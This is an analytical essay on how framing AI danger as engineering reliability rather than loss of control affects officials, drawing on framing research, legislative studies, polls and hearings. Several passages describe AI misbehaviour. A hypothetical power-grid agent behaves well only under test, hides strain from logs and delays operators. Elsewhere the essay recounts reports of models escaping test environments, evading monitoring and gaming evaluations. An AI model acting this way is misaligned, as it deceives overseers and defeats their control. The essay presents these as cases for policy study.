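# Why officials respond to AI danger described as an engineering-reliability problem

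## What the engineering-reliability framing of AI danger says

The engineering-reliability framing, also called the accident framing, describes the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) as failures of a technical system to do what its builders intended. For example, a self-driving car misreads the road, or a program that runs a power station receives data unlike its training data, and people get hurt. On this account, better design, more testing and closer oversight reduce the danger. The main rival framing is loss of control, in which highly capable AI systems act against human wishes in ways people cannot correct, with human extinction as the worst case.

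Since at least 2017, some people who worry about that worst case have argued that officials would be more willing to listen if they heard about accidents. These officials are elected legislators and their staff, political appointees, career civil servants and military officers, and they may not all respond the same way.

### What a frame does

Entman (1993) wrote in *Framing* that to frame an issue is "to select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more salient". A full frame includes a problem, its cause, a moral judgement and a recommended remedy. Entman's example is American news coverage of the Cold War. Reporters presented foreign civil wars as the problem and communist rebels as the cause, judged the rebels guilty of atheistic aggression, and commended American support for the other side.

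Wording can change choices even when the facts stay the same. In the experiment Entman cites, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that threatened 600 lives. One would save 200 people for certain; the other had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Seventy-two percent chose the certain option. When the researchers described the same programmes to another group by the number of deaths, so that the certain option meant 400 people would die, 22 percent chose it.

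Entman concluded that what a frame omits may matter as much as what it includes. He also warned that a frame may not affect readers, because they bring their own settled ideas to a text. So the claim that officials respond better to talk of accidents needs evidence.

### Accident, misuse, structure, reliability, assurance

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) defines an accident as "unintended and harmful behavior" that emerges from the poor design of a real-world AI system. Misuse is harm that somebody intended, such as fraud using a faked voice. Structural risk is harm that arises from incentives and competition between actors, and it can occur even when every machine works as designed and nobody intends harm. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) illustrates structural risk with the European railways of 1914, whose interlocking timetables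 forced governments into rapid, all-or-nothing mobilisation. Historians still argue over how much that contributed to the First World War.

Real events often fall under more than one of these headings. When an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system, which would make the death a technical accident. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough to stop, but engineers had switched off the emergency brake. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than its competitors. The company's new chief executive was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit at the time.

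In engineering, reliability is the probability that a system performs its specified function under stated conditions for a stated time. It is written R(t) = P(T > t), where T is the time of the first failure under those conditions. This probability is meaningful only once someone has specified what counts as a failure and where the system will operate. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) therefore requires a reliability claim to come with a definition of failure, an "operational envelope" (the users, inputs and tools for which the claim holds) and documented evidence. The evidence stops being valid when the developer changes the model, the documents it draws on or the tools it can use.

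A capable system can therefore be unreliable. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took four measures from aviation, nuclear power and similar industries and applied them to AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by taking actions. The measures are consistency, robustness to changed conditions, predictability of failure, and safety, meaning limited damage. To measure consistency, they run an agent repeatedly on one task, find its success rate p, and compute (2p − 1)². An agent that succeeds half the time scores 0, while one that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, because users know what to expect.

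Rabanser and colleagues calculate their safety score by multiplying the probability that an agent breaks a rule by the average severity of the breaches, then subtracting the result from one. An agent that does the gravest class of harm in one task out of a hundred would score 0.99, which looks excellent. For that reason, they keep safety out of the overall average and treat it as a hard limit. Across 15 models and 24 months of releases, they found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy. They exclude "value alignment", the match between a system's aims and human ones, so a reliability score of this kind does not directly measure whether a system has acquired aims of its own.

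Assurance is the evidence and argument, such as tests, audits and documents, that justify confidence in a system. One common form is the safety case, which Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, define as a structured argument, backed by a body of evidence, that a system is safe. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches skilled people across most kinds of mental work.)

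Documents written for governments treat loss of control as part of the same subject as reliability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment that grew out of the 2023 summit of governments at Bletchley Park, lists "loss of control" next to "reliability challenges" under the heading of malfunctions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* covers loss-of-control assessment in the same chapter as routine system evaluations, under a subtitle that includes the phrase "Trustworthy, Reliable and Secure AI Ecosystem". The two framings can cover the same events, but speakers who use them say different things about those events.

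### One blackout, described twice

Power grids are a recurring example in this literature. In a hypothetical case, a utility lets an AI agent set the output of each of its power stations. During a long heat wave, the agent drives the turbines past their limits, the operators try to override it too late, and a region loses power.

An engineer might say that the developer had trained and tested the agent on ordinary summers, that the heat pushed the sensor readings outside that range, that the agent's forecasts went wrong while its stated confidence stayed high, and that no alarm returned the decision to a person.

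Someone worried about loss of control might instead say that training rewarded the agent for revenue and that it came to pursue revenue for its own sake. In this account, the agent performed well in tests because it could tell when it was being tested. It had learned that operators reduced its authority when they saw signs of strain, so it kept those signs out of the logs. When the operators finally tried to step in, it delayed them.

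| | The system failed outside its tested conditions | The system pursued its own ends |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | A component ran beyond its proven range | A capable agent worked against its operators |
| Cause | Gaps in training data, testing and alarms | Aims that training produced and nobody intended |
| Judgement | The developer or the utility was careless | Building such an agent was reckless |
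| Remedy | Tests at extreme loads, hard limits on turbine speed, incident reports | Withhold such power from AI, limit its capability, or do not build it |
| Facts kept | The weather, the test range, the missing alarm, who signed the approval | The learned aim, the clean logs, the good behaviour under test |
| Facts dropped | What the agent was aiming at, and whether it behaves the same when nobody is watching | The worn turbines, the hurried purchase, the cheap fixes that might have sufficed |

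Neither version has room for the rival utility that had already automated and was undercutting prices, which is where a structural account would begin.

In a real case, investigators would have to find out which version was true, and the answer would change what they did next. Shah and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, call the event a mistake if the AI system causes harm without "knowing" it, as when an agent burns out a transmission line because it is unaware that the line needs maintenance. They call it misalignment if the system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend, and they use "know" broadly enough to include a bias that training has instilled. In their view, standard safety engineering suits mistakes because no adversary is involved. For misalignment, they borrow from computer security and treat the AI as an untrusted insider. They judge severe harm from mistakes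 to be significantly less likely than severe harm from misuse or misalignment, so they leave mistakes out of their plan.

The difference matters for testing. A turbine behaves the same whether or not an inspector is present, but Bengio and colleagues report that AI models now more commonly distinguish test settings from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before release. An official who has heard only the engineer's version of the blackout would have little reason to ask whether a model's test results can be trusted.

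Reliability engineers have begun to extend their methods to such cases. Pan and colleagues discuss recent security evaluations in which AI agents broke out of the enclosed environments meant to hold them and affected real systems. They break these events, which an advocate of the loss-of-control framing would call escapes, into failures at four levels: the agent found a route out, its control loop did not stop it at the boundary, it took unauthorised actions, and people oversaw the test environment poorly. They advise specifying an agent's work as carefully as a junior operator's, while restricting its authority as one would for an untrusted account. This is close to DeepMind's idea of the untrusted insider, though Pan and colleagues make no claim about the agent's motives.

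### Where the accident framing came from

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* gave the framing its modern form. Researchers at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley wrote it for other machine-learning researchers. It uses an imaginary office-cleaning robot to illustrate five kinds of failure. The robot might knock over a vase because that is quicker than going around it, or switch off its own vision because its reward depends on seeing no mess. It might throw away something valuable because nobody can check every decision, push a wet mop into an electrical socket while experimenting, or apply habits learned in one workplace to another where they are dangerous.

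At the time, much public discussion of AI accidents concerned superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people. Amodei and colleagues thought that invoking such extreme scenarios was unnecessary and led to imprecise speculation. They wanted problems that researchers could run experiments on straight away, and they chose the language of engineering reliability because they thought it was more accurate and productive for research. They left open the possibility of catastrophe, writing that the risk of larger accidents was harder to gauge and that a principled approach to safety should stay relevant as systems grew more powerful.

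A year later, Lee Sharkey made the case for using the same language as a tool of persuasion. The essay *An intervention to shape policy dialogue, communication, and AI research norms*, published on 1 October 2017, urged the AI safety community to say "AI accidents" more often and "AI risk" less. Sharkey openly aimed to steer policy and research through strategic choice of words, and compared this to choosing between "gun control" and "gun violence prevention". The essay takes its definition of an AI accident from Amodei and colleagues and sets no upper limit on how large an accident can be. The term covers a car crash, a household robot cooking the cat when told to cook something for dinner, and a superintelligent machine destroying humanity in pursuit of a badly chosen goal.

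Sharkey expected the word "accident" to help with officials in two ways. It rules out malice, which makes the subject harder to dismiss as science fiction. It also spares people from having to raise human extinction themselves, which risks ridicule in a hierarchical organisation such as a government department. If the agenda item is AI accidents of every size, the largest ones are already included, and somebody has to argue for removing them. Persuasion was not the only motive, since Sharkey also thought the term more accurate than "AI risk". The essay relies on plausible reasoning, however, and doesn't test how anyone responds to the term. Readers objected at once. One pointed out that an accident is a departure from normal behaviour, while the worry about advanced AI is that its normal behaviour would be destructive. Another predicted that advocates would get people to agree to prevent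 accidents in general while having something far more specific in mind.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe reported that by 2019 the division of AI risks into accidents and misuse had become a prevailing approach. They accepted both terms but objected that both direct policy to the last step before the harm. People who think about accidents will try to make the engineer more careful or competent, while those who think about misuse will try to change a malicious user's motives or cut off access. Neither group is likely to ask why Uber's engineers felt they had to disable a brake. For problems of that kind, Zwetsloot and Dafoe recommended shared norms and institutions, and more historians and social scientists among the people who advise on AI. Krueger (2023) criticized the division more sharply in *Why I hate the “accident vs. misuse” AI x-risk dichotomy*.

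The fullest version for policymakers came from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. In *AI Accidents* (2021), Arnold and Toner sorted failures into three kinds, using a scheme from DeepMind's safety team. In a failure of robustness, unexpected inputs make a system malfunction. In a failure of specification, the system pursues something subtly different from what its designer intended. In a failure of assurance, people cannot adequately monitor or control the system in operation. This sense of "assurance" is narrower than the general one.

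Twelve fictional scenarios, most of them based on real incidents, illustrate the scheme. Unusual glare over the Bering Strait causes an American missile-defence system to detect launches that never happened and fire interceptors. Chinese commanders mistake the interceptors for an attack and retaliate. A utility causes two blackouts. In the first, an engineer at the grid operator lets simulated data into a public feed, and the utility's software shuts down several major plants. A year later, the corrected software keeps generating power to sell at high prices during a heat wave until the turbines break, because its algorithm ignores wear. In New York, a program that assigns ambulances sends them all to a few hospitals in Queens on New Year's Day, and dispatchers who notice the odd pattern assume the program is right.

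One scenario in Arnold and Toner's brief comes close to the loss-of-control story. Managers at a chip factory tell their software to minimise unplanned outages on the packaging line, and it destroys the factory's six lithography machines, since a line with no chips to package can never break down. Arnold and Toner also note, in a single sentence, that an AI system might resist control as a strategy learned in training. They thus included that danger while using the language of accidents, though a hurried reader could easily miss it.

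They made four recommendations to the US government:

- Collect and share reports of AI accidents and near misses, as the National Transportation Safety Board does for aviation, with confidentiality for companies or, for some incidents, compulsory disclosure.
- Pay for research on AI safety, which received almost none of the billions that government and industry were spending on AI.
- Develop standards and the capacity to test against them, including a national AI testbed at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency.
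- Work with other countries, possibly including China, which faces the same risk of accidents.

Arnold and Toner used the word "accident" because they thought that fragile software in critical systems was an urgent danger in itself, and their brief does not recommend the word for its effect on an audience. Their vivid scenarios still reached the defence press. *How AI Could Go Disastrously Wrong*, Tadjdeh's column for the defence-industry magazine *National Defense*, opened with the phantom missiles and called them a "doomsday storyline". In the column, Toner named robustness as a top concern for the military. Its readers could therefore consider a nuclear war started by a computer without being told about a machine with a will of its own.

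By May 2023, the argument that this framing is more persuasive had returned in a post on the discussion forum LessWrong. *Proposal* urged people to call the danger from unaligned AI an "accident risk", like accidents with heavy machinery. It includes two imaginary conversations with invented figures. The listener has about a 10 percent chance of looking into the matter when the advocate talks about existential risk, and a 30 percent chance when the advocate talks about accidents. One commenter replied that a powerful and alien mind choosing to destroy humanity sounded more like war than an accident.

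The framing could appeal to officials for four reasons. It sounds nonpartisan, because no party favors unreliable machines. It avoids the association with science fiction, because it doesn't depend on machines turning against their makers. It fits work that agencies already do, such as certifying aircraft and investigating crashes. And it implies familiar remedies, such as tests, audits and incident reports.

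## Why it sounds nonpartisan, and how "safety" became a party word

A position issue is one on which people want different things, such as whether the state should ban alcohol. On a valence issue, such as government corruption, nearly everyone wants the same thing, and the parties compete over which of them is more likely to deliver it. The political scientist Donald Stokes drew this distinction in *Spatial Models of Party Competition* (1963), which argued against the common picture of politics as a left-right line along which parties move to get closer to voters.

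Many later models combine the two ideas and score a voter's support for a party as u = v − (x − p)², where x is the policy the voter wants, p is the policy the party offers, and v is the party's valence. Magyar, Wagner and Zur, in *Party strategies*, describe valence as a party's image on matters such as competence, integrity and unity. If all voters want the same policy and all parties offer it, the squared term is zero and parties can compete only on v.

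The accident framing presents AI danger as a problem no party wants, like turbines burning out or ambulances going to the wrong hospital. A legislator can therefore agree to prevent it without conceding anything to the other side. Since nobody intended the harm, the speaker doesn't have to name a villain. Talking about AI and discrimination, misinformation or corporate greed draws the speaker into long-standing party arguments about race, speech or wealth. A speaker can sound like an engineer and avoid those arguments by talking about untested software instead.

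That can't be the whole explanation, because nobody favours losing control of machines or going extinct either. If the two framings differ in how partisan they sound, the difference probably comes from the policy each one implies, or from the people and causes listeners associate with it.

### What divided state legislators

The most detailed evidence on how AI becomes partisan comes from American state legislatures. For *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) invited 7,355 state legislators in December 2021 to answer a survey about AI, and 129 offices in 44 states responded. The researchers also followed four AI laws, passed between 2019 and 2022, through hearings, debates and votes.

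The parties agreed when the questions were general. Ninety-six percent of respondents supported careful management of AI, which is close to a pure valence question. Sixty-five percent preferred to start regulating immediately rather than wait, with no significant difference between the parties. Forty-five percent favoured requiring companies to carry out risk assessments for certain AI products, again with no significant party difference. More specific questions gave mixed results.

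| View of the state legislators surveyed | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| AI's social and ethical risks are a major concern | 76% | 70% |
| Would support legislation on privacy | 70% | 61% |
| Prefer formal government regulation to softer oversight | 67% | 38% |
| Risks outweigh benefits: self-driving vehicles | 28% | 31% |
| Risks outweigh benefits: personalised recommendations | 53% | 48% |
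| Risks outweigh benefits: police use of AI | 51% | 18% |
| Risks outweigh benefits: autonomous weapons | 65% | 29% |

Only about 2 percent of the legislators invited took part, and about 43 of the respondents were Democrats. A sample this small could easily show a ten-point gap between the parties by chance, or miss a real one. The large differences over policing, weapons and formal regulation are therefore more reliable than the apparent agreement elsewhere.

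Self-driving vehicles are the standard example of an AI accident, and the parties barely differed on them. But an issue can be nonpartisan because neither side is very worried about it, and fewer than a third of each party thought the risks of self-driving vehicles outweighed the benefits. Some accidents also fall in areas where the parties disagree. Legislators would see the missile-defence failure in Arnold and Toner's scenarios as a military matter, and Democrats and Republicans were 36 points apart on autonomous weapons.

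Jacobson and colleagues use the term "partisan triggers" for the features of a debate that can make legislators fall back on party loyalty. They name four: how advocates define the problem, which policy tool they propose, who takes part, and which established policy area the issue gets attached to. Advocates of a new issue have some choice about the policy area. For example, a bill on police cameras can be a crime bill, a privacy bill or a government computing bill. Jacobson and colleagues call the search for the friendliest area "subsystem shopping".

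In 2019, Greg Chaney, a Republican legislator in Idaho, proposed a bill on pretrial risk assessment, software that helps to decide which defendants can go free before trial. Supporters first argued that the software could be racially biased, and the bill required proof that it was not. A fellow representative denied that such bias existed. A lawyer for the state's defence attorneys said that the existing bail system was the real injustice and called the bill a "solution in search of a problem". Chaney then argued instead that nobody could tell how much weight the software gave to each factor, and that "at a minimum we need to see inside the black box". The legislature removed the requirement to show that the tools were unbiased, kept the public's right to inspect the documents behind them, and passed the bill unanimously. The bail insurance industry, which stood to lose business if courts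 released more defendants without bail, helped the bill pass.

In 2019, Illinois passed a law with support from both parties that required employers to notify applicants, and get their consent, before using AI to review video interviews. Two years later, the legislature considered an amendment requiring employers who relied on AI alone to choose whom to interview in person to report the race and ethnicity of applicants and hires. The amendment had no enforcement provisions, and Republican Representative Wheeler defended it as "dipping our toe in the water". A small group of Republicans in each chamber still voted against it.

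A 2021 Colorado bill required insurers to test their pricing systems for discrimination and report the results. Ten insurance associations asked legislators to reject it or change it radically, while twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it. No academics testified, and the bill passed on a party-line vote. The next year, a stronger measure paused the purchase of facial recognition systems by police and public schools. Some Republicans voted for it, including vocal opponents of the insurance bill, and all six academics who gave evidence favoured it. The software's makers were nearly alone in opposing the measure, and the people who would use the software were divided.

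None of these laws dealt with a system running out of control, and the study did not compare the accident framing with any other, but its findings still bear on the claim that the framing sounds nonpartisan. Chaney's second argument, that nobody should rely on a machine that nobody can inspect, was close to an engineer's. It succeeded where the argument from racial bias had failed. Legislators of both parties were equally willing to consult academics on specific questions of ethics or security, though Democrats were more willing to listen to them in general. This gives some support to the idea that a technical expert can speak to both parties.

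The remedy in the Colorado insurance bill was testing and reporting, the same kind that Arnold and Toner recommended for AI accidents, but the bill divided the legislature completely. So whether officials treat a test as neutral depends on what it looks for and who has to pay for it. The facial recognition bill suggests that strong measures can also win support from both parties, since it stopped purchases outright, although it restrained public bodies and not private businesses.

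Jacobson and colleagues conclude that the early agreement on AI came from choices advocates made while the parties' views were still unsettled, not from anything about the technology. They thought this period was ending. They studied only laws that passed, so they could not observe bills that failed because of partisanship.

### "Safety" in 2025

In 2023 the British government used the word "safety" in the name of an international summit on AI, and Britain and the United States then used it in the names of new institutes for testing advanced AI models. Both institutes had dropped the word by the middle of 2025, even though it might seem the least partisan one available.

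Vice President J. D. Vance told an international AI summit in Paris on 11 February 2025 that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety, and that the future of AI would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety" (*Remarks*, 2025). As Shivaram (2025) reported for National Public Radio, Vance was echoing President Trump's criticism of the Biden administration's more cautious approach.

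In fifteen minutes, Vance linked safety to several older disputes, including those over the size of government and the power of business. He warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry as it was taking off. He said that when a large established company asks for safety regulation, officials should ask whether the rule would benefit the public or the company. He also criticised European rules on what he called "so-called misinformation", and mocked image generators that had portrayed George Washington as black. None of this was about whether AI systems work properly, but a listener could come away thinking that people who ask for AI safety want more regulation and less free speech, and hold a particular view of race.

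His suspicion of large companies also weakens the idea that officials treat engineers as neutral authorities. Many of the people best qualified to describe how advanced AI fails are employees of the companies that build it. If officials see these engineers' warnings as an attempt to keep out competitors, they will hold the engineers' technical expertise against them.

Vance did not reject safety as a goal. He said near the end that his argument did not mean "all concerns about safety go out the window", and he praised "reliable power plants" in the same sentence that dismissed hand-wringing. In Stokes's terms, he was turning a valence issue into a position issue. Everyone could still oppose accidents, but he was asking how much growth they would give up to prevent them.

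Three days later in Munich, Britain's Technology Secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the new name reflected a focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would not work on "bias or freedom of speech". Kyle said its work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had concentrated on security from the start.

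A Labour government renamed an institute that a Conservative government had founded, but neither party was taking the word "safety" from the other. In a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the change matched what the public expected of such a body. His department would continue to deal with bias outside the institute, through a research competition and its work on AI assurance. He also told the committee that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them, and that the country must not ignore this. The institute therefore kept loss of control within its scope, although its name no longer included the word most often used for that risk.

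Some experts doubted that so little had changed. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* quoted Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches data and AI, as one of those who objected to the agency's move towards national security. They thought the new name narrowed the range of people the agency was meant to protect.

In the United States the change followed party lines more closely. On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration had set up, would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CIO Dive quoted his complaint about censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) reported that the centre would study "demonstrable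 risks", including cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The Washington AI Network's *Commerce Secretary Lutnick Announces New Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) reported that at a reception that evening Lutnick described a place where people would "voluntarily go to drive analysis and standards".

Carvao (2025) found Lutnick's statement somewhat contradictory because he promised both that the centre would uphold national security standards and that standards would no longer limit innovators. The two promises are consistent if he used "standards" to mean both tests of what a model can do, which he wanted, and rules about what a company may release, which he did not.

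The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 kept much of the engineering vocabulary. It recommends investment in the interpretability, control and robustness of AI systems because unpredictable systems are hard to use in defence and other work where lives are at stake. It also calls for better evaluations, which it describes as how the industry measures performance and reliability. The same plan recommends that NIST remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guidance on managing AI risk.

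"Robustness", "reliability" and "evaluation" survived a change of government that "safety" did not, which is the best evidence that engineering language is acceptable to both parties. "Control" survived too, but it belongs equally to the rival framing. However, the plan uses these words to argue for faster and wider use of AI. A general who wants a more reliable weapon will pay for research on robustness without accepting any restriction on building the weapon. Advocates should be slow to assume that officials who use their vocabulary also accept their remedy.

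### Whether the issue is still bipartisan

One could fairly reply that politicians fought over the word "safety" while the public and many legislators still agreed about the danger. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a September 2026 poll of 2,140 American adults, in which 64 percent thought AI was developing too quickly, including 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans. About eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, with similar shares in both parties.

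The size of the gap over speed is uncertain. YouGov (2026) found a gap of only five points around the start of June, with 71 percent of Democrats and 66 percent of Republicans saying AI was advancing too quickly. The gap was 22 points in September, but that may be due to differences in wording or sampling, so the two polls don't establish that the parties moved apart over the summer. In both polls, majorities of each party were on the same side.

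In the same poll, 23 percent of adults trusted the Democrats more on the issue, 21 percent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 percent trusted neither. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, add that only about half of each party's supporters thought their party better equipped to handle AI. Neither party therefore has an advantage in the formula's v, as one would expect of an issue that no party yet owns.

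These results only partly support the accident framing. The goal that Democrats and Republicans widely shared was keeping AI under human control, which is the language of the loss-of-control framing. If ordinary voters in both parties already accept that framing, advocates may not need to talk about reliability to avoid a partisan reaction. The poll did not survey officials, who may differ from voters because they also answer to donors, party leaders and agencies. Ortutay and Sanders note that Trump opposed slowing AI development for fear of losing ground to China, although 54 percent of Republicans thought it was going too fast.

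There is less evidence from officials themselves. On 13 October 2026, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, and Mike Rounds, the Republican chairman of a Senate subcommittee on cybersecurity, wrote jointly to the White House. The Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach* quotes their request for a national response built around "standards, testing, auditing, and defensive AI". They wanted more independent testing of advanced models, and enough money and expertise for CAISSI, the successor to CAISI. CAISSI got its name after the federal government replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in September.

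In the state survey, support for increasing government capacity and expertise in AI was about 31 points lower among Republicans than among Democrats. Rounds signed a letter requesting money for that purpose. One senator proves little about a party, but he is an example of a Republican official accepting a remedy that many Republicans had resisted.

It is less clear that a reliability framing persuaded Rounds. The senators described tens of thousands of incidents under examination, in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic had escaped closed environments, bypassed safeguards and evaded monitoring. This is a loss-of-control problem with an engineering remedy. They also presented it alongside cyber defence, which is Rounds's field and one where Republicans have long accepted a role for government. Jacobson and colleagues would call this choice subsystem shopping.

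A week earlier, Cantwell had published her own framework, which the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026) presents as a response to "catastrophic risks and other AI harms". The announcement of the joint letter describes testing models for serious national security risks. The difference resembles what happened in Idaho, where the sponsor narrowed the problem to win over doubters. But the two documents had different purposes, and no record shows what the senators negotiated.

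### Who bears the risk, and who can stop the system

People can agree that AI should not fail without agreeing on who decides what counts as failure. An insurer's pricing software can predict claims accurately, never crash, and still charge members of one racial group more. Colorado's Democrats considered that a fault to test for. Republicans disputed the size of the problem and AI's role in it. Measuring reliability could not have settled the dispute, because the parties disagreed about what the software was supposed to do.

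The same is true of how much failure to tolerate. If a utility hands its power stations to an AI agent, the company saves on staff while its customers endure any blackouts. A regulator might accept one serious failure in ten years, or one in a hundred years. A stricter limit protects customers better but costs the company more. Calling a blackout an accident leaves open which of them should bear the burden, and a speaker who wants both parties' votes has a reason not to raise that question.

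People who want AI developed carefully still disagree about who should have authority over it. In a Fox News poll, eight in ten voters favoured a careful approach to developing AI. Asked who should oversee it, 28 percent chose the technology industry, 26 percent state governments, 24 percent Congress and 11 percent the president.

This question is sharpest when it concerns who may halt a system. Suppose the utility's engineers see odd readings during the heat wave. If they shut the agent down and it was working properly, they have cut power for nothing. A company making that decision will weigh lost revenue. If a federal agency makes it, many Republicans will object to the agency's power, and whoever is out of office may distrust its judgement. In August 2026, a group of senators asked the administration to work with Congress on a public, statutory process for evaluating the most advanced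 models. Their letter, the Office of Senator Schiff's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), argues that companies need clear rules and that the government must be able to "act quickly when genuine risks arise". A test can provide evidence of a genuine risk, but a law has to specify whose judgement of that evidence is final. That person's independence also matters, and PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) raised this concern in November about the renamed centre, CAISSI.

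So the framing postpones political conflict more than it removes it, which can be useful. Jacobson and colleagues suggest that a vague definition of the problem may help to pass a first law, and that Democrats may accept a weak measure as a step towards a stronger one. But they also describe some of the agreement they found as a possible "pseudo-consensus". Republicans may have backed the same weak measure because it signalled approval of the technology and helped to prevent stricter rules. Representative Flowers, an Illinois Democrat, saw a similar danger in the hiring law, where a duty to notify applicants might do nothing about discrimination while giving employers cover to use the software.

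## Why it avoids the association with science fiction

An official might avoid the subject of AI risk out of party loyalty, but also for fear of looking foolish. *Are AI existential risks real* (2025), a commentary from the Washington research institute Brookings, says policymakers tend to dismiss talk of human extinction as "overblown and speculative". This is an informed impression, since the commentary cites no survey of officials. The commentary largely shares the policymakers' view, and repeats a remark attributed to the AI researcher Andrew Ng that compares such worries to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

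Ridicule makes it harder for officials to win support. Legislators need votes, staff and committee time from their colleagues, and a colleague who has laughed at one proposal will probably discount the next. Civil servants and military officers need superiors who will defend an agenda item to more senior officials. A newspaper can easily mock a member of Congress for fearing robots, and an election opponent can do more damage with the same charge. Constituents are even harder to deal with, because they expect an answer of a sentence or two. A voter may well ask whether the danger being described has ever happened, and human extinction has not.

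An official also has more to lose by predicting a disaster that doesn't come than by keeping quiet about one that does. The false prediction may make the official look silly for years, while an official who kept quiet shares the blame with everyone else.

Accident language avoids this association by pointing to things that have already happened. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and AI entrepreneur, used it before a Senate subcommittee in May 2023 (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*). He spoke of the "inherent unreliability" of current systems and gave examples. A chatbot had accused a law professor of sexual harassment and cited a Washington Post article that did not exist. Another system, which its maker had rushed out to millions of children, told a user posing as a 13-year-old how to lie to her parents about a trip with a 31-year-old man. A senator can repeat either story at a public meeting, because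 listeners only have to believe that a company released a product before it worked.

The framing offers less protection from the association with science fiction as the accidents get larger. Sharkey's category runs from car crashes to the destruction of humanity, but only the smaller accidents have precedents. The framing may therefore get people to discuss AI accidents while leaving them free to stop before the extreme cases, which are embarrassing to discuss because nothing like them has happened.

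### Two exchanges in 2023

On 30 March 2023, Peter Doocy of Fox News asked President Biden's press secretary about two AI warnings within about a minute (White House, *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre*, 2023). He began with an open letter from that week in which, he said, a thousand of "the world's smartest people" had warned of profound risks to society and humanity. They wanted regulation, and Doocy asked whether the government would regulate.

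Jean-Pierre replied that the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which the administration had published the previous October, addressed several of the letter's concerns. She said a "comprehensive process" was under way to give the federal government a consistent approach.

Doocy then quoted Eliezer Yudkowsky, an expert from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI. Yudkowsky had written that without an indefinite pause in AI development "literally everyone on Earth will die". "Would you agree that does not sound good?" Doocy asked. The room laughed, as did Jean-Pierre, who remarked on his delivery. "It sounds crazy. But is it?" he said. She mentioned the comprehensive process again. When he asked whether Biden worried that AI could become self-aware, she replied that the administration was taking the matter very seriously, called his summary dramatic,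 and thanked him "for the drama".

The two exchanges differed in too many ways to be a controlled comparison, even though they involved the same reporter and official on the same afternoon. A thousand people had signed the first warning, while the second came from one person and Doocy delivered it as a joke. The letter, which got a straight answer, also warned about loss of control rather than unreliable products, though in calmer words. According to the Brookings commentary, it asked, "Should we risk loss of control of our civilization?" The laughter may have had more to do with the second warning's flat prediction that everyone would die, and with Doocy's timing, than with the kind of danger he was describing.

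Jean-Pierre's policy answer was also much the same both times. What the laughter gave her was an easy way to leave the subject.

Nobody laughed when Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, raised the dangers of AI at a Senate hearing he chaired on 16 May. He opened the hearing by playing a clone of his voice reading a statement written by ChatGPT, and he said recent advances were "no longer fantasies of science fiction". He listed harms people had already seen, such as disinformation, housing discrimination and voice-cloning fraud. His "biggest nightmare" was the loss of millions of jobs.

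Blumenthal's first question was about reliability, and it also raised a possible remedy. He said that ChatGPT makes mistakes and that people were asking chatbots about life-or-death matters such as drug interactions. He noted that NIST already ran an accuracy test for facial recognition, and asked Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, whether independent laboratories should publish scorecards for AI models, like the nutrition labels on food. Altman thought it was a great idea.

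Blumenthal then quoted Altman's 2015 statement that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He suggested that Altman "may have had in mind the effect on" jobs, and asked him what his biggest nightmare was.

Altman did not correct Blumenthal. He talked about employment and advised the senators to think of the company's latest model as "a tool, not a creature". Christina Montgomery of IBM talked about retraining workers. Marcus objected that he did not think employment was Altman's worst fear, and that Altman had never told them what it was. Given a second chance, Altman said he feared that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world", and that if the technology went wrong, "it can go quite wrong". Blumenthal thanked him and gave the floor to the next senator.

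Senator Blumenthal softened Altman's claim about extinction after reading it, and Altman then softened it again. This led to a conversation about job training. Blumenthal may have misunderstood the sentence, or he may have wanted to introduce a subject he had prepared. Altman had a reason for restraint because he ran a company whose product the senators were thinking of regulating.

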